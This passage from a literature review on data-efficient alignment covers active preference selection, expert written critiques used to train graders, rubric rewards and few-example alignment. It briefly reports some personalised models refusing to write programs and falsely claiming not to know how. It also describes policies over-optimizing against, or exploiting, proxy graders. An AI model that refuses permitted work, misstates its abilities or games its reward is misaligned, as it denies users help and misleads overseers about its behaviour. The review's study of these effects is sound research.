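| Large model over small model (DeltaQwen) | 0 | +13.7 | +10.0 |
| DRTS | 2 | +12.7 | +31.2 |
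| DeltaUCB | 2 | +12.0 | +33.9 |

Training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB gave a better DPO model than training on 60,000 pairs chosen at random or by the standard bandit rules. The claim that one-sixth of the data is enough comes from this result. The savings were much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 chosen pairs to match training on the full dataset without active selection.

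Double Thompson sampling did worse than random selection because it found two good answers, as it was designed to do, and DPO learned little from comparing them.

The Bradley-Terry formula partly explains this. If two answers' rewards differ by 0.2, a judge picks the worse one 45% of the time, and DPO then pushes the policy the wrong way. If they differ by 3, this happens only 5% of the time. With a wide gap, the two answers are also more likely to differ in something important rather than only in wording.

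Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) went further in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, proposing that a model can improve by learning from the difference between two answers even when both are worse than its own. In their simplest experiment, they measured "quality" by counting bold section headings. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 5.9 per answer. Training it to imitate answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. Training it instead with DPO to prefer three headings over two raised the average to 81.1, and reversing the preference cut it to 1.1.

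The model had learned the direction of the difference between the examples and went far beyond either one, until nearly every word was a heading. This shows that a consistent difference can have a strong effect in DPO, and that the result can overshoot badly if the difference isn't quite what people want.

Geng and colleagues' larger test started from Tülu 3, an open model whose developers had spent about $10,000 using GPT-4o to judge answers from much stronger models. Geng and colleagues replaced the judge and the stronger models with a simple rule, which was to always prefer a 3-billion-parameter model's answer to a 1.5-billion-parameter model's. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model matched Tülu 3's average score on 11 benchmarks. The preferred answers had to be roughly as good as the starting model's own, but beyond that, the difference in quality between the preferred and rejected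 answers mattered most.

This complicates the case for active learning. When the gap is wide enough, the algorithm can often guess the label, so there is little reason to ask an expert. DeltaQwen, in the table, always treats the answer from a 32-billion-parameter model as better than the answer from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. It used no labels and produced the best DPO model.

It also gave by far the worst reward model and did much less well with two other training algorithms. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety, since the two answers always came from the same two models. Model size is also a poor guide when a specialist would disagree with the larger model. An expert's labels are most valuable in those cases, but neither experiment tested one.

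### The theoretical case for close calls

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue for asking about near-ties. They want a reward model that ranks every pair in a fixed collection correctly, so the size of the gap between two items matters only because it affects how hard their order is to determine.

Suppose the data put one pair's reward difference between 0.5 and 3.5, and another's between −0.2 and 0.4. The first range is entirely above zero, so we already know which answer in that pair is better, and only the second pair's order is in doubt. Standard methods would still choose the first pair because its range is wider. Zhao and Jun's simpler algorithm takes half the width of each range and subtracts the distance of its midpoint from zero. This gives 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 for the first pair and 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 for the second, so it chooses the second.

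They prove that this can save a lot of labels. In one example, $d$ unrelated pairs all have a reward difference of 1, except for one near-tie with a difference of ε. Always asking about the widest range takes on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ labels, because it keeps returning to pairs whose order is settled. Zhao and Jun's rule takes on the order of $d + 1/\varepsilon^2$. For 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. This example is favourable, though, and if all 100 pairs were near-ties, both methods would need about 10,000.

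They prove that, for a second, more elaborate algorithm, the main term in the number of labels is close to the lowest possible when preferences aren't too lopsided. To get this guarantee, the algorithm has to ask all its questions again at the end, because the proof requires labels on pairs that didn't depend on earlier answers.

In tests on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, reward models trained on comparisons chosen by the simpler rule predicted people's choices more accurately than those trained on comparisons chosen at random or by four established methods. Zhao and Jun kept the language model frozen and trained only a weighted sum of its features. This matches the theory but is much simpler than ordinary reward-model training. They also used the reward models to pick the best of eight answers. Two other reward models generally rated the answers picked with their method higher,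 although some differences were within the margin of error.

Labeling near-ties looks less useful when the aim is to train a policy. If two answers differ by 0.1 in reward, choosing the worse one loses only 0.1. In the example above, half of the 200 labels go to the pair where a mistake matters least. Zhao and Jun acknowledge that the link between a more accurate reward model and a better-aligned language model is still an open question.

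Very lopsided preferences cause the opposite problem. If one answer's reward is higher by 10, the other wins about once in 22,000 comparisons, so it takes many labels to tell whether the difference is 10 or 12. *Avoiding exp(R) Scaling in RLHF Through Preference-Based Exploration* notes that the guarantees for earlier online methods, active or not, require a number of labels that grows exponentially with the range of rewards, and proves that for a new algorithm the number grows only polynomially. This improvement would matter most for questions with objectively correct answers.

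An algorithm can also explore by changing the policy instead of filtering its answers. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds a bonus during online training for answers whose reward difference is still uncertain given the comparisons so far. The bonus can also be used with DPO, without a separate reward model.

### When random pairs do just as well

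*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active selection in online DPO, with AI judges supplying the labels. The experiments used four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, three sets of 10,000 examples (harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions), and judges ranging from a small, weak reward model to GPT-5.

The active rule first selects the prompts on which the policy's answers have the highest entropy, meaning that the policy spreads its probability over many different answers. From these prompts, it then takes the pairs of answers with the largest difference in implicit reward. An answer's implicit reward is calculated from its probabilities under the policy and the reference model, using DPO's formula.

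Random pairs gave a higher average win rate than active selection in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and model, including all six with a judge from the GPT-5 family. When GPT-5 itself judged a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, random pairs led to a 54.7% win rate against the starting model, and active selection to 49.0%. Some of active selection's ten wins came in settings where random runs had collapsed.

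Active selection also took 181 seconds for each cycle of querying and updating, against 9 seconds for random selection. That 20-fold difference is a serious objection when an AI judge supplies cheap labels. It matters less when a specialist spends ten minutes on each comparison, since saving one label could easily justify three minutes of computing, but active selection mostly saved no labels in these experiments.

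Active selection did prevent some collapses. When a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model was trained for harmlessness with a safety reward model as the judge, random selection reduced its average accuracy on seven general benchmarks by 9.6 points, while active selection left it unchanged. The three random runs varied widely, which suggests that one failed badly while the others were fine. With the weakest judge, accuracy fell by 12.4 points with random selection and 0.4 points with active selection.

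This protection didn't carry over to general instructions, where Gemma lost more than nine points on average under both rules with one of the judges. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained with the weakest judge lost 9.4 points under active selection but gained 1.1 with random pairs.

### What could reconcile the findings

The three main experiments differ in several ways at once.

| | What the labels train | Pair chosen | Source of answers | Compared with |
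|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asghari and colleagues | A reward model, which trains the policy | Most uncertain outcome | Current policy, 16 per prompt | Offline RLHF; online RLHF with random pairs |
| Melikidze and colleagues | A policy through DPO, or a reward model | Largest plausible gap | 30 different models | Random pairs from the same models |
| Oh and colleagues | A policy through online DPO | Largest gap in the policy's implicit reward | Current policy | Random pairs from the same policy |

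Part of the conflict comes from the baselines. Asghari and colleagues measured their tenfold saving against offline training, while Oh and colleagues used online training for random selection too. The fair comparison in Asghari and colleagues' experiment is between the two online versions. Choosing pairs helped less there, but it still helped, so the baseline can't be the whole explanation.

Using a separate reward model probably matters more. Asghari and colleagues' method trains the reward model on the most uncertain pairs, but six of every eight pairs used to train the policy match an answer from the top of the reward model's ranking with one from the bottom. This gives the reward model informative labels while training the policy mostly on pairs with large gaps between the answers. DPO has to use the same pair for both purposes.

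The results of Melikidze and colleagues fit this explanation. Compared with random selection, choosing the most uncertain pair made the DPO model worse by 3 points and the reward model better by 1.9. (They treat differences under 2 points on the reward-model benchmark as noise, so the second result is only suggestive.)

The way Oh and colleagues estimated the gap may also have hurt their results. Their rule favours pairs that the policy already ranks with confidence. If the judge agrees with the ranking, DPO changes the policy little. At an implicit reward difference of 3, the update has about a tenth of the weight it would have at zero. At the start of training, the policy is identical to the reference model, so every difference is zero and the rule provides no basis for choosing between pairs.

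Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, make a related criticism of selecting pairs by a reward model's score gap. A pair chosen this way teaches little if the language model has already learned the preference. Their method estimates how much each pair would change the current model, and predicts which prompts are worth answering before generating any answers. It cut computation threefold, but they didn't design it to save expert labels.

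High entropy isn't a good measure of ignorance about preferences either. A request for a poem has many possible answers whether or not the reward model knows which ones people like. Concentrating on certain prompts also reduces their variety, which Hou and colleagues found valuable when training reward models. The other two methods used one labelled pair for every prompt they processed, and selected only which answers to compare.

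The pool of answers limits how much any rule for choosing pairs can help. If quality follows a bell curve, two random answers differ by 1.1 standard deviations on average, while the best and worst of 16 differ by 3.5. Picking the extremes triples the gap, but the gap is still small when all the answers come from one policy, because their quality varies little. Answers from thirty models of different sizes vary much more. This could explain why choosing pairs helped DPO so much more in ActiveUltraFeedback, although Asghari and colleagues' gain shows that a varied pool isn't necessary when there is a separate reward model.

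The number of prompts explains less, because Oh and colleagues used 10,000 examples and Melikidze and colleagues already saw large gains with 5,000 to 10,000. Selection also helped in both of the other experiments, which used models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, larger than any that Oh and colleagues used. This counts against Oh and colleagues' suggestion that modern models learn so much in pretraining that selection has little left to improve.

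Nobody has yet changed these factors one at a time. A direct test would keep Oh and colleagues' models, prompts and judges, and replace only their selection rule with DRTS or DeltaUCB. A second test would add a separate reward model. Until someone runs these tests, a team with few expert labels has better reason to use active selection when training a reward model online than when choosing DPO pairs from a single policy's answers.

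Such a team can also choose whom to ask. Liu and colleagues describe methods that select the comparison and the annotator together, so that a question about drug interactions would go to the pharmacist rather than the surgeon. This may suit a small panel of specialists better than a large crowd, because specialists differ more in what they know and those differences are easier to identify in advance.

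Carefully selecting the samples didn't help when Ye and Benton's expert (a stronger AI model) gave feedback as written comments, which can contain far more information than a comparison.

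## Do an expert's written comments teach more than choices?

An expert's written comments should teach a reward model more per answer than her choices do, because they can state her reasons. When a doctor picks answer A over answer B, the model has to infer why from many other choices. If she writes that B never mentions alcohol, the model gets the reason from her first comment, and the same omission may occur in hundreds of other answers. Comments did teach more per answer in experiments where AI models gave the feedback in place of experts, although training still took thousands of comments. Results with human commenters are more mixed and depend heavily on how the training method uses the comments.

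### Training, stopping and asking again

Ye and Benton's method is a loop that uses a cheap grader's scores as the proxy reward. In their experiments, the grader was the same language model as the policy.

1. *Train.* Reinforcement learning shifts the policy toward answers that the grader scores highly.
2. *Stop.* At intervals, the expert scores about 100 of the policy's new answers. Training stops once these scores have clearly fallen.
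3. *Comment.* The expert writes detailed comments on the current policy's answers.
4. *Update.* The grader learns from the comments, and training continues.

In the first of two settings, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote thousand-word stories on 500 suggested topics, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for alignment experiments based on about 300 research proposals, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. Each expert wrote a long critique of each answer, then scored it out of 100.

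Training directly on the expert's scores raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. The performance gap recovered is the share of this improvement that a method using less expert feedback achieves. The table shows this share for each way of using the comments, with the approximate number of expert reports.

| How the grader used the comments | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Plans (Haiku 4.5) |
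|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8% | 39% |
| As a marking guide in its prompt | up to 35%, from 3,000 reports | up to 35%, from 3,000 reports |
| As training data, lighter version | 80%, from 7,500 reports | 100%, from 10,000 reports |
| As training data, heaviest version | 100%, from 50,000 reports | 100% |

Most of these totals are estimates based on the savings that Ye and Benton give. For stories, they say the marking guide needed about 3,000 reports, 50 times fewer than direct training, which implies about 150,000 for direct training. Fine-tuning needed up to 20 times fewer reports to recover 80% of the gap, and 3 times fewer to recover all of it. For plans, a marking guide needed 30 times fewer reports and fine-tuning needed 10 times fewer. The totals for plans assume a starting point of 100,000 reports.

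Even the grader that used no comments had some help from the expert. The expert scored the policy's answers every 50 to 100 steps so that Ye and Benton could keep the last version of the policy from before the scores fell.

### Comments in the grader's prompt

The expert model made each marking guide, or rubric, by comparing its own gradings of ten answers with the weak grader's, then writing out what to look for and how many points to give. Few of the 3,000 reports were used to write these guides, since most were used to choose between candidate guides and check for over-optimization.

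Almost all of the improvement came from the first guide. Later guides, written after the policy had changed, barely helped. Ye and Benton interpret this to mean that a grader's judgment becomes harder to correct through its prompt once a policy has trained against the grader.

With Haiku, the guide did no better than the plain grader. Haiku was already a much better judge of plans than Qwen was of stories, and Ye and Benton suggest that more capable models may gain less from explicit guidance.

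They also put five of the expert's complete gradings in the prompt as examples. Policies over-optimized against these graders even sooner than against graders with a guide. With around 5,000 reports, giving each story topic its own examples recovered about 35% of the gap, but the same approach didn't help for Haiku. Using the comments to rewrite the policy's own prompt, without any training, recovered none of the gap for stories and 25% for plans.

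### Comments as training data

Fine-tuning the grader on the expert's gradings worked much better. The grader learned to reproduce the expert's critique, deliberation about the score, and score. In the lightest version for stories, it started with 3,000 gradings and received 1,500 more after every 500 steps of policy training. The heaviest version started with 20,000 and added 10,000 every 800 steps. Because these graders were harder to exploit, Ye and Benton updated them on a fixed schedule instead of waiting for the expert's scores to fall.

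The first batch of gradings has to be large, because fine-tuning on a small number made the grader agree less with the expert than it had before. Agreement recovered only with more data and several training passes over that data.

To test whether the later rounds mattered, Ye and Benton trained a new policy from scratch against the story grader from each round. The policy trained against the first grader, which had been given comments only on the original model's stories, didn't recover the full gap, but those trained against the second and third graders did. This suggests that comments on a partly trained policy's stories are worth collecting, though the later graders had also been given more comments in total. For Haiku, additional rounds often did little to improve the grader's agreement with the expert.

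### Scores without reasons, and reasons without scores

The most important comparison used the same number of stories as the heaviest version but discarded the expert's comments, so the grader learned to predict only the score. In every round, the policy over-optimized against this grader within 200 steps. Fresh scores restored the grader's agreement with the expert each time, but the agreement soon collapsed again.

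Ye and Benton also tried the reverse, keeping the comments and discarding the scores. The grader read a story together with the expert's comments and wrote its own grading. After removing any gradings that mentioned the comments, they fine-tuned the grader to produce the rest from the story alone. This recovered about 80% of the gap, as much as training on the same number of full gradings. A human expert could therefore leave out the scores, which people often find hard to assign consistently.

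However, the scores-only grader had a second disadvantage because it gave a score directly, while the other graders wrote a critique first. Some of their robustness may come from reasoning before scoring rather than from the expert's comments. A fairer control would be a grader that writes its own critique but learns only from scores or choices.

### Predicting whether a grader will help

Ye and Benton used advantage correlation to judge a grader without a full training run. An answer's advantage is its score minus the average score for that prompt. The correlation measures how closely the grader and the expert agree on which answers to a prompt are above average.

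Suppose the expert gives four stories on one topic 40, 50, 60 and 70. The average is 55, so the advantages are −15, −5, +5 and +15. The grader gives the same stories 60, 50, 70 and 80, for advantages of −5, −15, +5 and +15. It scores ten points higher on average and puts the two worst stories in the wrong order, but the correlation between the two sets of advantages is still 0.8. The higher scores don't count against the grader because the training algorithm also uses only advantages. The overall figure is the average correlation across prompts.

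A positive correlation predicts improvement because of how reinforcement learning changes the policy. To a first approximation, a small training step changes each answer's probability in proportion to its current probability and its advantage under the grader:

$$\Delta\pi(y \mid x) \approx \eta\,\pi(y \mid x)\,A_{\text{grader}}(x,y),$$

where η is the size of the step. Multiplying each change by the expert's score and adding them up gives the change in the expert's average score:

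$$\Delta J_{\text{expert}} \approx \eta \times \text{average of } \big(A_{\text{expert}} \times A_{\text{grader}}\big).$$

The expert's advantage can replace the expert's score here because the grader's advantages average to zero. In the example, the four products are 75, 75, 25 and 225. Their average is 100, so a small step should raise the expert's score despite the grader's mistake.

In practice, this approximation was too optimistic, usually predicting gains even while the expert's scores were falling. Ye and Benton suggest that this is because quality can collapse suddenly, for example when stories become incoherent or far too long. The correlation was more useful for choosing between graders made in the same way, since the grader with the higher correlation usually led to better training.

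The correlation also falls during training, and it falls faster for graders that are easier to exploit. This is probably because training removes the differences on which the grader and the expert agree. Suppose both reward coherence, but the grader also gives ornate prose higher scores and the expert gives it lower ones. At first, the stories differ mainly in coherence, so the two mostly agree. Once nearly all the stories are coherent, they differ mainly in how ornate they are, and the correlation may become negative even though the grader's scoring hasn't changed.

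Ye and Benton's finding that careful selection of answers doesn't help also rests on this measure. They compared choosing answers at random, choosing those on which the grader's repeated scores varied most, and choosing those on which it disagreed most with the expert. The difference between two guides written from the same answers was larger than the differences between the averages for these selection rules. The test covered only comments placed in the prompt, where a grader can use five or ten at a time, so careful selection might still help with fine-tuning.

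Measuring the correlation precisely takes about 1,000 expert-scored answers. If a team has only a few specialists, checking the grader could use up most of the time they have to teach it.

### Could people write this many comments?

At ten minutes each, 3,000 reports would take one person 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work. Ten thousand would take ten months, and 50,000 would take more than four years. Ten minutes is optimistic for reading a thousand-word plan and writing a detailed critique. At half an hour each, ten specialists would need about three months to write 10,000 reports, and each new batch of 1,500 would delay training by about two weeks. This would be feasible for a large company but not for a hospital with three specialists.

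Crowds can write comments in large numbers. In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recruited over 7,000 people from more than 80 countries and published comments on about 82,000 AI answers. They asked for 50 to 250 words per comment and assigned three to five people to each task. They kept the three comments that agreed most closely, because outlying opinions seemed to be mostly mistakes. This filter is sensible for a crowd, but on a specialist question it may discard the comment of the only person who noticed the problem.

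Nobody has run Ye and Benton's loop with people. Like Google DeepMind's simulated judge, their AI experts never got tired and also judged the final results. Their scores did vary somewhat. Opus 4.1's scores for the same story, for example, had a standard deviation of four to five points. The experiments covered two tasks with only one or two runs per method, and otherwise identical runs sometimes produced quite different results.

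### What happened with human commenters

Early results were encouraging. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), Scheurer, Campos and colleagues wrote comments on 100 AI summaries of Reddit posts, had a version of GPT-3 revise the summaries, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on the revisions. Human judges preferred the fine-tuned model's summaries to those written by Reddit users 51% of the time.

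The result didn't hold when other people wrote the comments. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023), paid annotators wrote them, and using 100 of their comments produced a model worse than the one that had written the original summaries. In their own comments, the researchers had often explained what a better summary should include, while the annotators' comments were more varied.

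A model fine-tuned with 5,000 comments beat new and better human summaries 31% of the time, against 23% for the original model. Choices were more effective here. A reward model trained on the same annotators' comparisons, used to pick the best of 64 summaries, beat every model fine-tuned on comments alone. Combining comments and choices worked best, winning 51% of the time. The data and human evaluations cost $40,000.

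Some of the apparent benefit of comments came from revision itself. When the model revised its summaries without seeing comments, judges preferred the new version 59% of the time, compared with 64% when it saw comments.

In *Data-Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models with Human Feedback Through Natural Language*, Jin, Mehri and colleagues (2023) collected 1,000 answers, each with a human critique and rewrite. They trained a 40-billion-parameter model on this data to revise ChatGPT's answers, and GPT-4 rated the revision better than the original 57% of the time. Gains levelled off at around 800 examples. But a model trained on the rewrites without the critiques was nearly as good. Human judges preferred the full version by only 54% to 46%.

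More recent studies use human comments to train graders, as Ye and Benton did with AI comments. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that graders often pick the right answer for the wrong reason. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the same answer as people, its main reasons didn't match theirs about a third of the time. A grader choosing between two options can easily be right by luck, and training on choices alone rewards lucky guesses as well. Giving a 7-billion-parameter grader extra reward for making the same main points as human commenters raised its average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 64.8%.

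*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the control that Ye and Benton's comparison lacked. Its baseline grader wrote a critique before each verdict but learned only from whether the verdict was right. Trained on 60,000 labelled pairs, it averaged 65.9% on seven benchmarks. Adding human comments on 12,000 of those pairs raised the average to 69.2%, so the comments helped even when both graders wrote a critique first.

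Li and colleagues used another AI model to turn each human comment into a checklist of points that a good critique should cover. They then trained a helper model to write similar checklists for the 48,000 pairs without comments, and rewarded the grader for covering the points. Simpler uses of the same comments helped much less. Fine-tuning the grader to imitate the comments slightly lowered its score, from 62.9% with no training to 61.4%, although a larger grader improved. Wang and colleagues' earlier method scored 66.3%, barely above using labels alone.

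Imitation worked for Ye and Benton, perhaps because their AI experts wrote out all the reasoning behind a score. The human comments, from HelpSteer3, average about 440 characters.

These gains show that comments contain information that choices don't, but not that comments are a better use of an expert's time. Li and colleagues added the comments to a fixed set of labels and didn't count the hours it took to write them.

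### The same experts, for the same time

Wu, Swearngin and colleagues did hold time constant in *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback* (2025). At Apple, 21 professional designers gave feedback on AI-generated app and web screens in four ways, spending ten and a half minutes on each. The researchers trained a reward model on each kind of feedback and used it to train a 32-billion-parameter model that writes interface code. They also checked how often their own blind choice between two screens matched the designer's.

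| Feedback | Items collected | Agreement with researchers | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better of two screens | 1,063 | 49% | Slightly worse |
| Typed comments | 152 | 57% | Little or none |
| Comments attached to part of the screen | 181 | 64% | Largest improvement |
| Editing the design directly | 64 | 76% | Improvement |

The designers made choices by far the fastest, but agreement was 49%, no better than chance. Software had already removed the obviously bad screens, so most of the pairs were close calls on which professionals disagree.

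Typed comments did poorly partly because the reward model didn't learn from them directly. A language model rewrote each screen to follow the comments, and the reward model learned to prefer the new version to the old one. This turned each comment back into a comparison, whose value depended on the rewrite. A model can easily follow "make this text larger" when it is attached to a particular box, but a general complaint about "poor information hierarchy" gives it little to act on. Wu and colleagues expect stronger models to make better use of general comments.

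With the attached comments on just 181 screens, the same method improved two other models, and judges preferred one of them to GPT-5. The reward model started from an existing model that could already recognise many design flaws. The judges were six members of the research team, who made only about 27 comparisons between each pair of models, so small differences in the ranking are uncertain.

### Making comments easier to give

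People also write less when they attach a comment to a specific place. Wu and colleagues' designers typed 42 characters per attached comment and 87 per ordinary one, and they made more comments per screen when attaching them (2.7 against 1.9). With text, an expert can similarly highlight a sentence and say what is wrong with it. *Text2Grad* (2025) describes a training method suited to such comments, which matches each part of a comment to the words it refers to and gives those words their own reward, so that one false sentence doesn't count against the accurate ones around it.

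With long answers, reading may take more of the expert's time than writing. Shi (2026), in *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, argues that researchers too often treat the interface as an implementation detail. One of his examples, DxHF, uses a language model to split two answers into separate claims. It links claims about the same point and fades those that matter less to the question. The expert can still open the full text, which matters because the model might leave out a mistake she would have caught.

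Another of Shi's examples groups similar behaviours of a simulated agent so that a person can compare whole groups at once. DxHF and this interface both collect preferences, but grouping could save even more work if it were used to collect comments. For example, an editor who noticed that forty stories all ended with a moral could write one comment that covered all of them.

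## Can a few examples or a marking guide replace comparisons?

A few examples can replace comparisons for teaching a model a style or format, and a marking guide can replace them when an expert can write down what a good answer needs. Both work best when the model already has the knowledge and skill for the task, and neither covers anything the expert didn't think to include.

### A thousand examples, or three

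In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts with good answers, without comparisons or reinforcement learning. They took 750 of these examples from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and wrote another 200 themselves in the tone of a helpful assistant. People judged LIMA's answers at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 65% of the time. Against GPT-4, the figure was 43%.

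Zhou and colleagues explained this with the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment only teaches it which style or format to use with people.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) went further in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* by skipping training altogether. Their method, URIAL, puts general instructions and three example answers, 1,011 tokens in total, in front of each question. With this prompt, the pretrained Mistral 7B averaged 4.63 out of 5 from AI judges, against 4.44 for the official fine-tuned version. On the weaker Llama 2 7B, URIAL scored 4.33 and the official RLHF version 4.47.

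Lin and colleagues also checked how often the aligned Llama 2 and its pretrained version would choose the same next token. The two models agreed 78% of the time, and most of the large differences were in words such as "However" and "Thank". Counting tokens makes alignment look shallower than it is, because at each step the pretrained model was given everything the aligned model had written so far, and a single early change could set the direction of the whole answer. Two answers may also match in nearly every word even though one says a patient "can" mix two drugs and the other says "cannot".

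Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, found that URIAL did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on another test, the chat benchmark MT-Bench, especially with more capable pretrained models. Adding more good examples to the prompt narrowed the gap.

### Style, reasoning and safety

The hypothesis has held up better for style than for reasoning. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) found that a handful of examples was enough to set a model's style, but that its results on mathematics and multi-step questions kept improving with more examples.

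Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tested how much of alignment a shallow change could reproduce. They trained only the last layer of Llama 2, which turns the model's internal state into probabilities for the next token, to imitate the official chat version. In the 7-billion-parameter model, this removed harmful answers as completely as full alignment did. Accuracy on school mathematics rose from 4% to 14%, while the chat version reached 23%.

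LIMA's examples raised the same model's mathematics score only to 6% and made its answers to dangerous requests more harmful than they were before any alignment. Only 13 of LIMA's 1,000 examples dealt with toxic or malicious prompts. URIAL, whose three examples include a reply to someone who wants to torture a friend, removed most of the harm.

The last-layer result doesn't mean that a few examples are enough for safety, because the layer learned from a chat model that Meta had already aligned using over a million comparisons. Finding a change can take many labels even if the change itself is simple.

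The same caution applies to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026), which measures superficiality by the length of the shortest program that gets a model to a given score. A program of 4,358 bits, about the size of a short paragraph, raised the pretrained Olmo3-32B to 72% on school mathematics, when none of the paper's pretrained models had started above 30%. But this measure counts only the finished program and leaves out the data and computing used to search for it. The result therefore shows that the model needs little information, but not how many expert labels it would take to supply that information.

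*Represented but misread* (2026) provides stronger evidence against the hypothesis. It intervened directly on models from before and after alignment and found that training had changed weights in the early layers and affected the quality of the models' judgments as well as the format of their output.

Small datasets have also drawn out advanced skills. *LIMO* (2025) reports that a model trained on hundreds of examples could solve competition-level mathematics problems. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the researchers built this dataset by sampling solutions to 2,125 problems from strong reasoning models and keeping the best 800. This method saves human labour only where such models already exist and someone can tell which solutions are good.

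### Turning demonstrations into comparisons

*Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues at Stanford, 2024) introduces DITTO, a method that needs fewer than ten demonstrations.

1. *Imitate.* The model trains briefly on the expert's demonstrations.
2. *Sample.* It writes several new answers to each demonstration's prompt.
3. *Compare.* DITTO assumes that the expert's answer beats every answer from the model, and that later versions of the model beat earlier ones. In each training batch, 70% of the comparisons set a demonstration against the current model, 20% set one against an earlier version, and 10% set two versions against each other.
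4. *Train and repeat.* DPO updates the model on these comparisons, and the new version writes the next set of answers.

Seven demonstrations, with ten answers to each prompt in each of four rounds, give 280 comparisons between the expert and the model and 4,200 between versions of the model. These comparisons are far from independent, since all their information about the expert comes from the same seven texts.

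Shaikh and colleagues tested DITTO on emails, blog posts and news articles by 20 authors, training Mistral 7B on seven texts by each. GPT-4 judged which method's output sounded more like the author. DITTO won 77% of its comparisons with the other methods. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same texts won 65% of its own, and GPT-4 with the texts in its prompt won 59%.

They then asked 16 people to supply four demonstration emails each and to choose blindly between the methods' attempts at new emails. DITTO won 69% of its comparisons, fine-tuning 55%, GPT-4 with the demonstrations in its prompt 52%, and GPT-4 with a prompt the participants had refined themselves 47%. DITTO's lead is clear, but with 128 comparisons per method, the order of the other three is uncertain.

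One of the researchers also labelled 500 comparisons between Mistral's own answers. Training on these comparisons worked less well than DITTO with four demonstrations. This is another example of the coverage problem, because if neither answer sounds like the author, choosing the better one gives the model little information about how the author writes. The test involved only one person, though.

DITTO's main assumption is that the expert's demonstrations are better than the model's answers. This is safe for personal style, because the expert's own writing is the best example of it, but less safe for facts. If a doctor's demonstration leaves out a drug interaction that the model's answer includes, DITTO treats the more complete answer as worse and trains the model to drop the warning. The assumption also gets weaker as the model improves, because more of the answers DITTO marks as inferior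 are good. Performance fell after about six rounds, which Shaikh and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

The training can also affect how a model responds to unrelated requests. Some of the personalised models refused to write programs and claimed not to know how. Switching off the added weights for those requests solved this.

### Learning from edits

Editing a draft is usually easier than writing one. Participants in the email study could start from GPT-4's drafts, and on average they changed nearly half the text. An edit also provides a comparison, since the expert presumably prefers her version to the original.

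Shaikh and colleagues didn't compare edited drafts with demonstrations written from scratch, so their study can't show which is better. The Apple designers' edits are more direct evidence that edits can train a model, but there were only 64 of them.

### Marking guides as rewards

An AI judge can turn a marking guide, or rubric, into a reward by checking an answer against each criterion and working out the share of points earned:

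$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

Here $w_j$ is the number of points for criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 otherwise. Once the guide exists, the judge can apply it to any number of answers without the expert.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used such guides to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with a separate guide for each prompt. The table shows results on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians. In the versions with a guide, the judge read all of it and gave one overall score instead of adding up points.

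| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| AI judge's overall score | 23.9% |
| AI judge's overall score, given a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubrics, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| AI-written rubrics, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics that an AI model wrote from reference answers worked about as well as rubrics written by physicians. An expert may therefore be able to write one good answer and leave the first draft of the rubric to a model. Using a good answer this way also seems much better than training a model to imitate it. But GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the main evaluation, so the trained model may have learned some of that judge's tendencies.

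Physician-written rubrics still take a lot of work. A single generic list did worse than separate rubrics because it missed what each question required. HealthBench has about 48,000 criteria for 5,000 conversations, or nearly ten each. At one minute per criterion, writing rubrics for the 3,500 prompts in this experiment would take about 560 hours.

Models may also learn style more easily than substance from rubrics. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 320 prompts with expert-curated criteria. After training, 30 of 81 validation answers met every criterion, up from 21. The largest gains were in style, phrasing and format, and the model still failed some factual criteria.

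### Full marks for a dangerous answer

One question in Gunjal and colleagues' dataset is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents for a full correction, but the reference answer is to start with about 150. GPT-4o wrote the rubric, though a doctor might well have written a similar one. The table lists simplified versions of the rubric's criteria, with scores for two invented answers.

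| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the correct formula | 5 | 5 | 5 |
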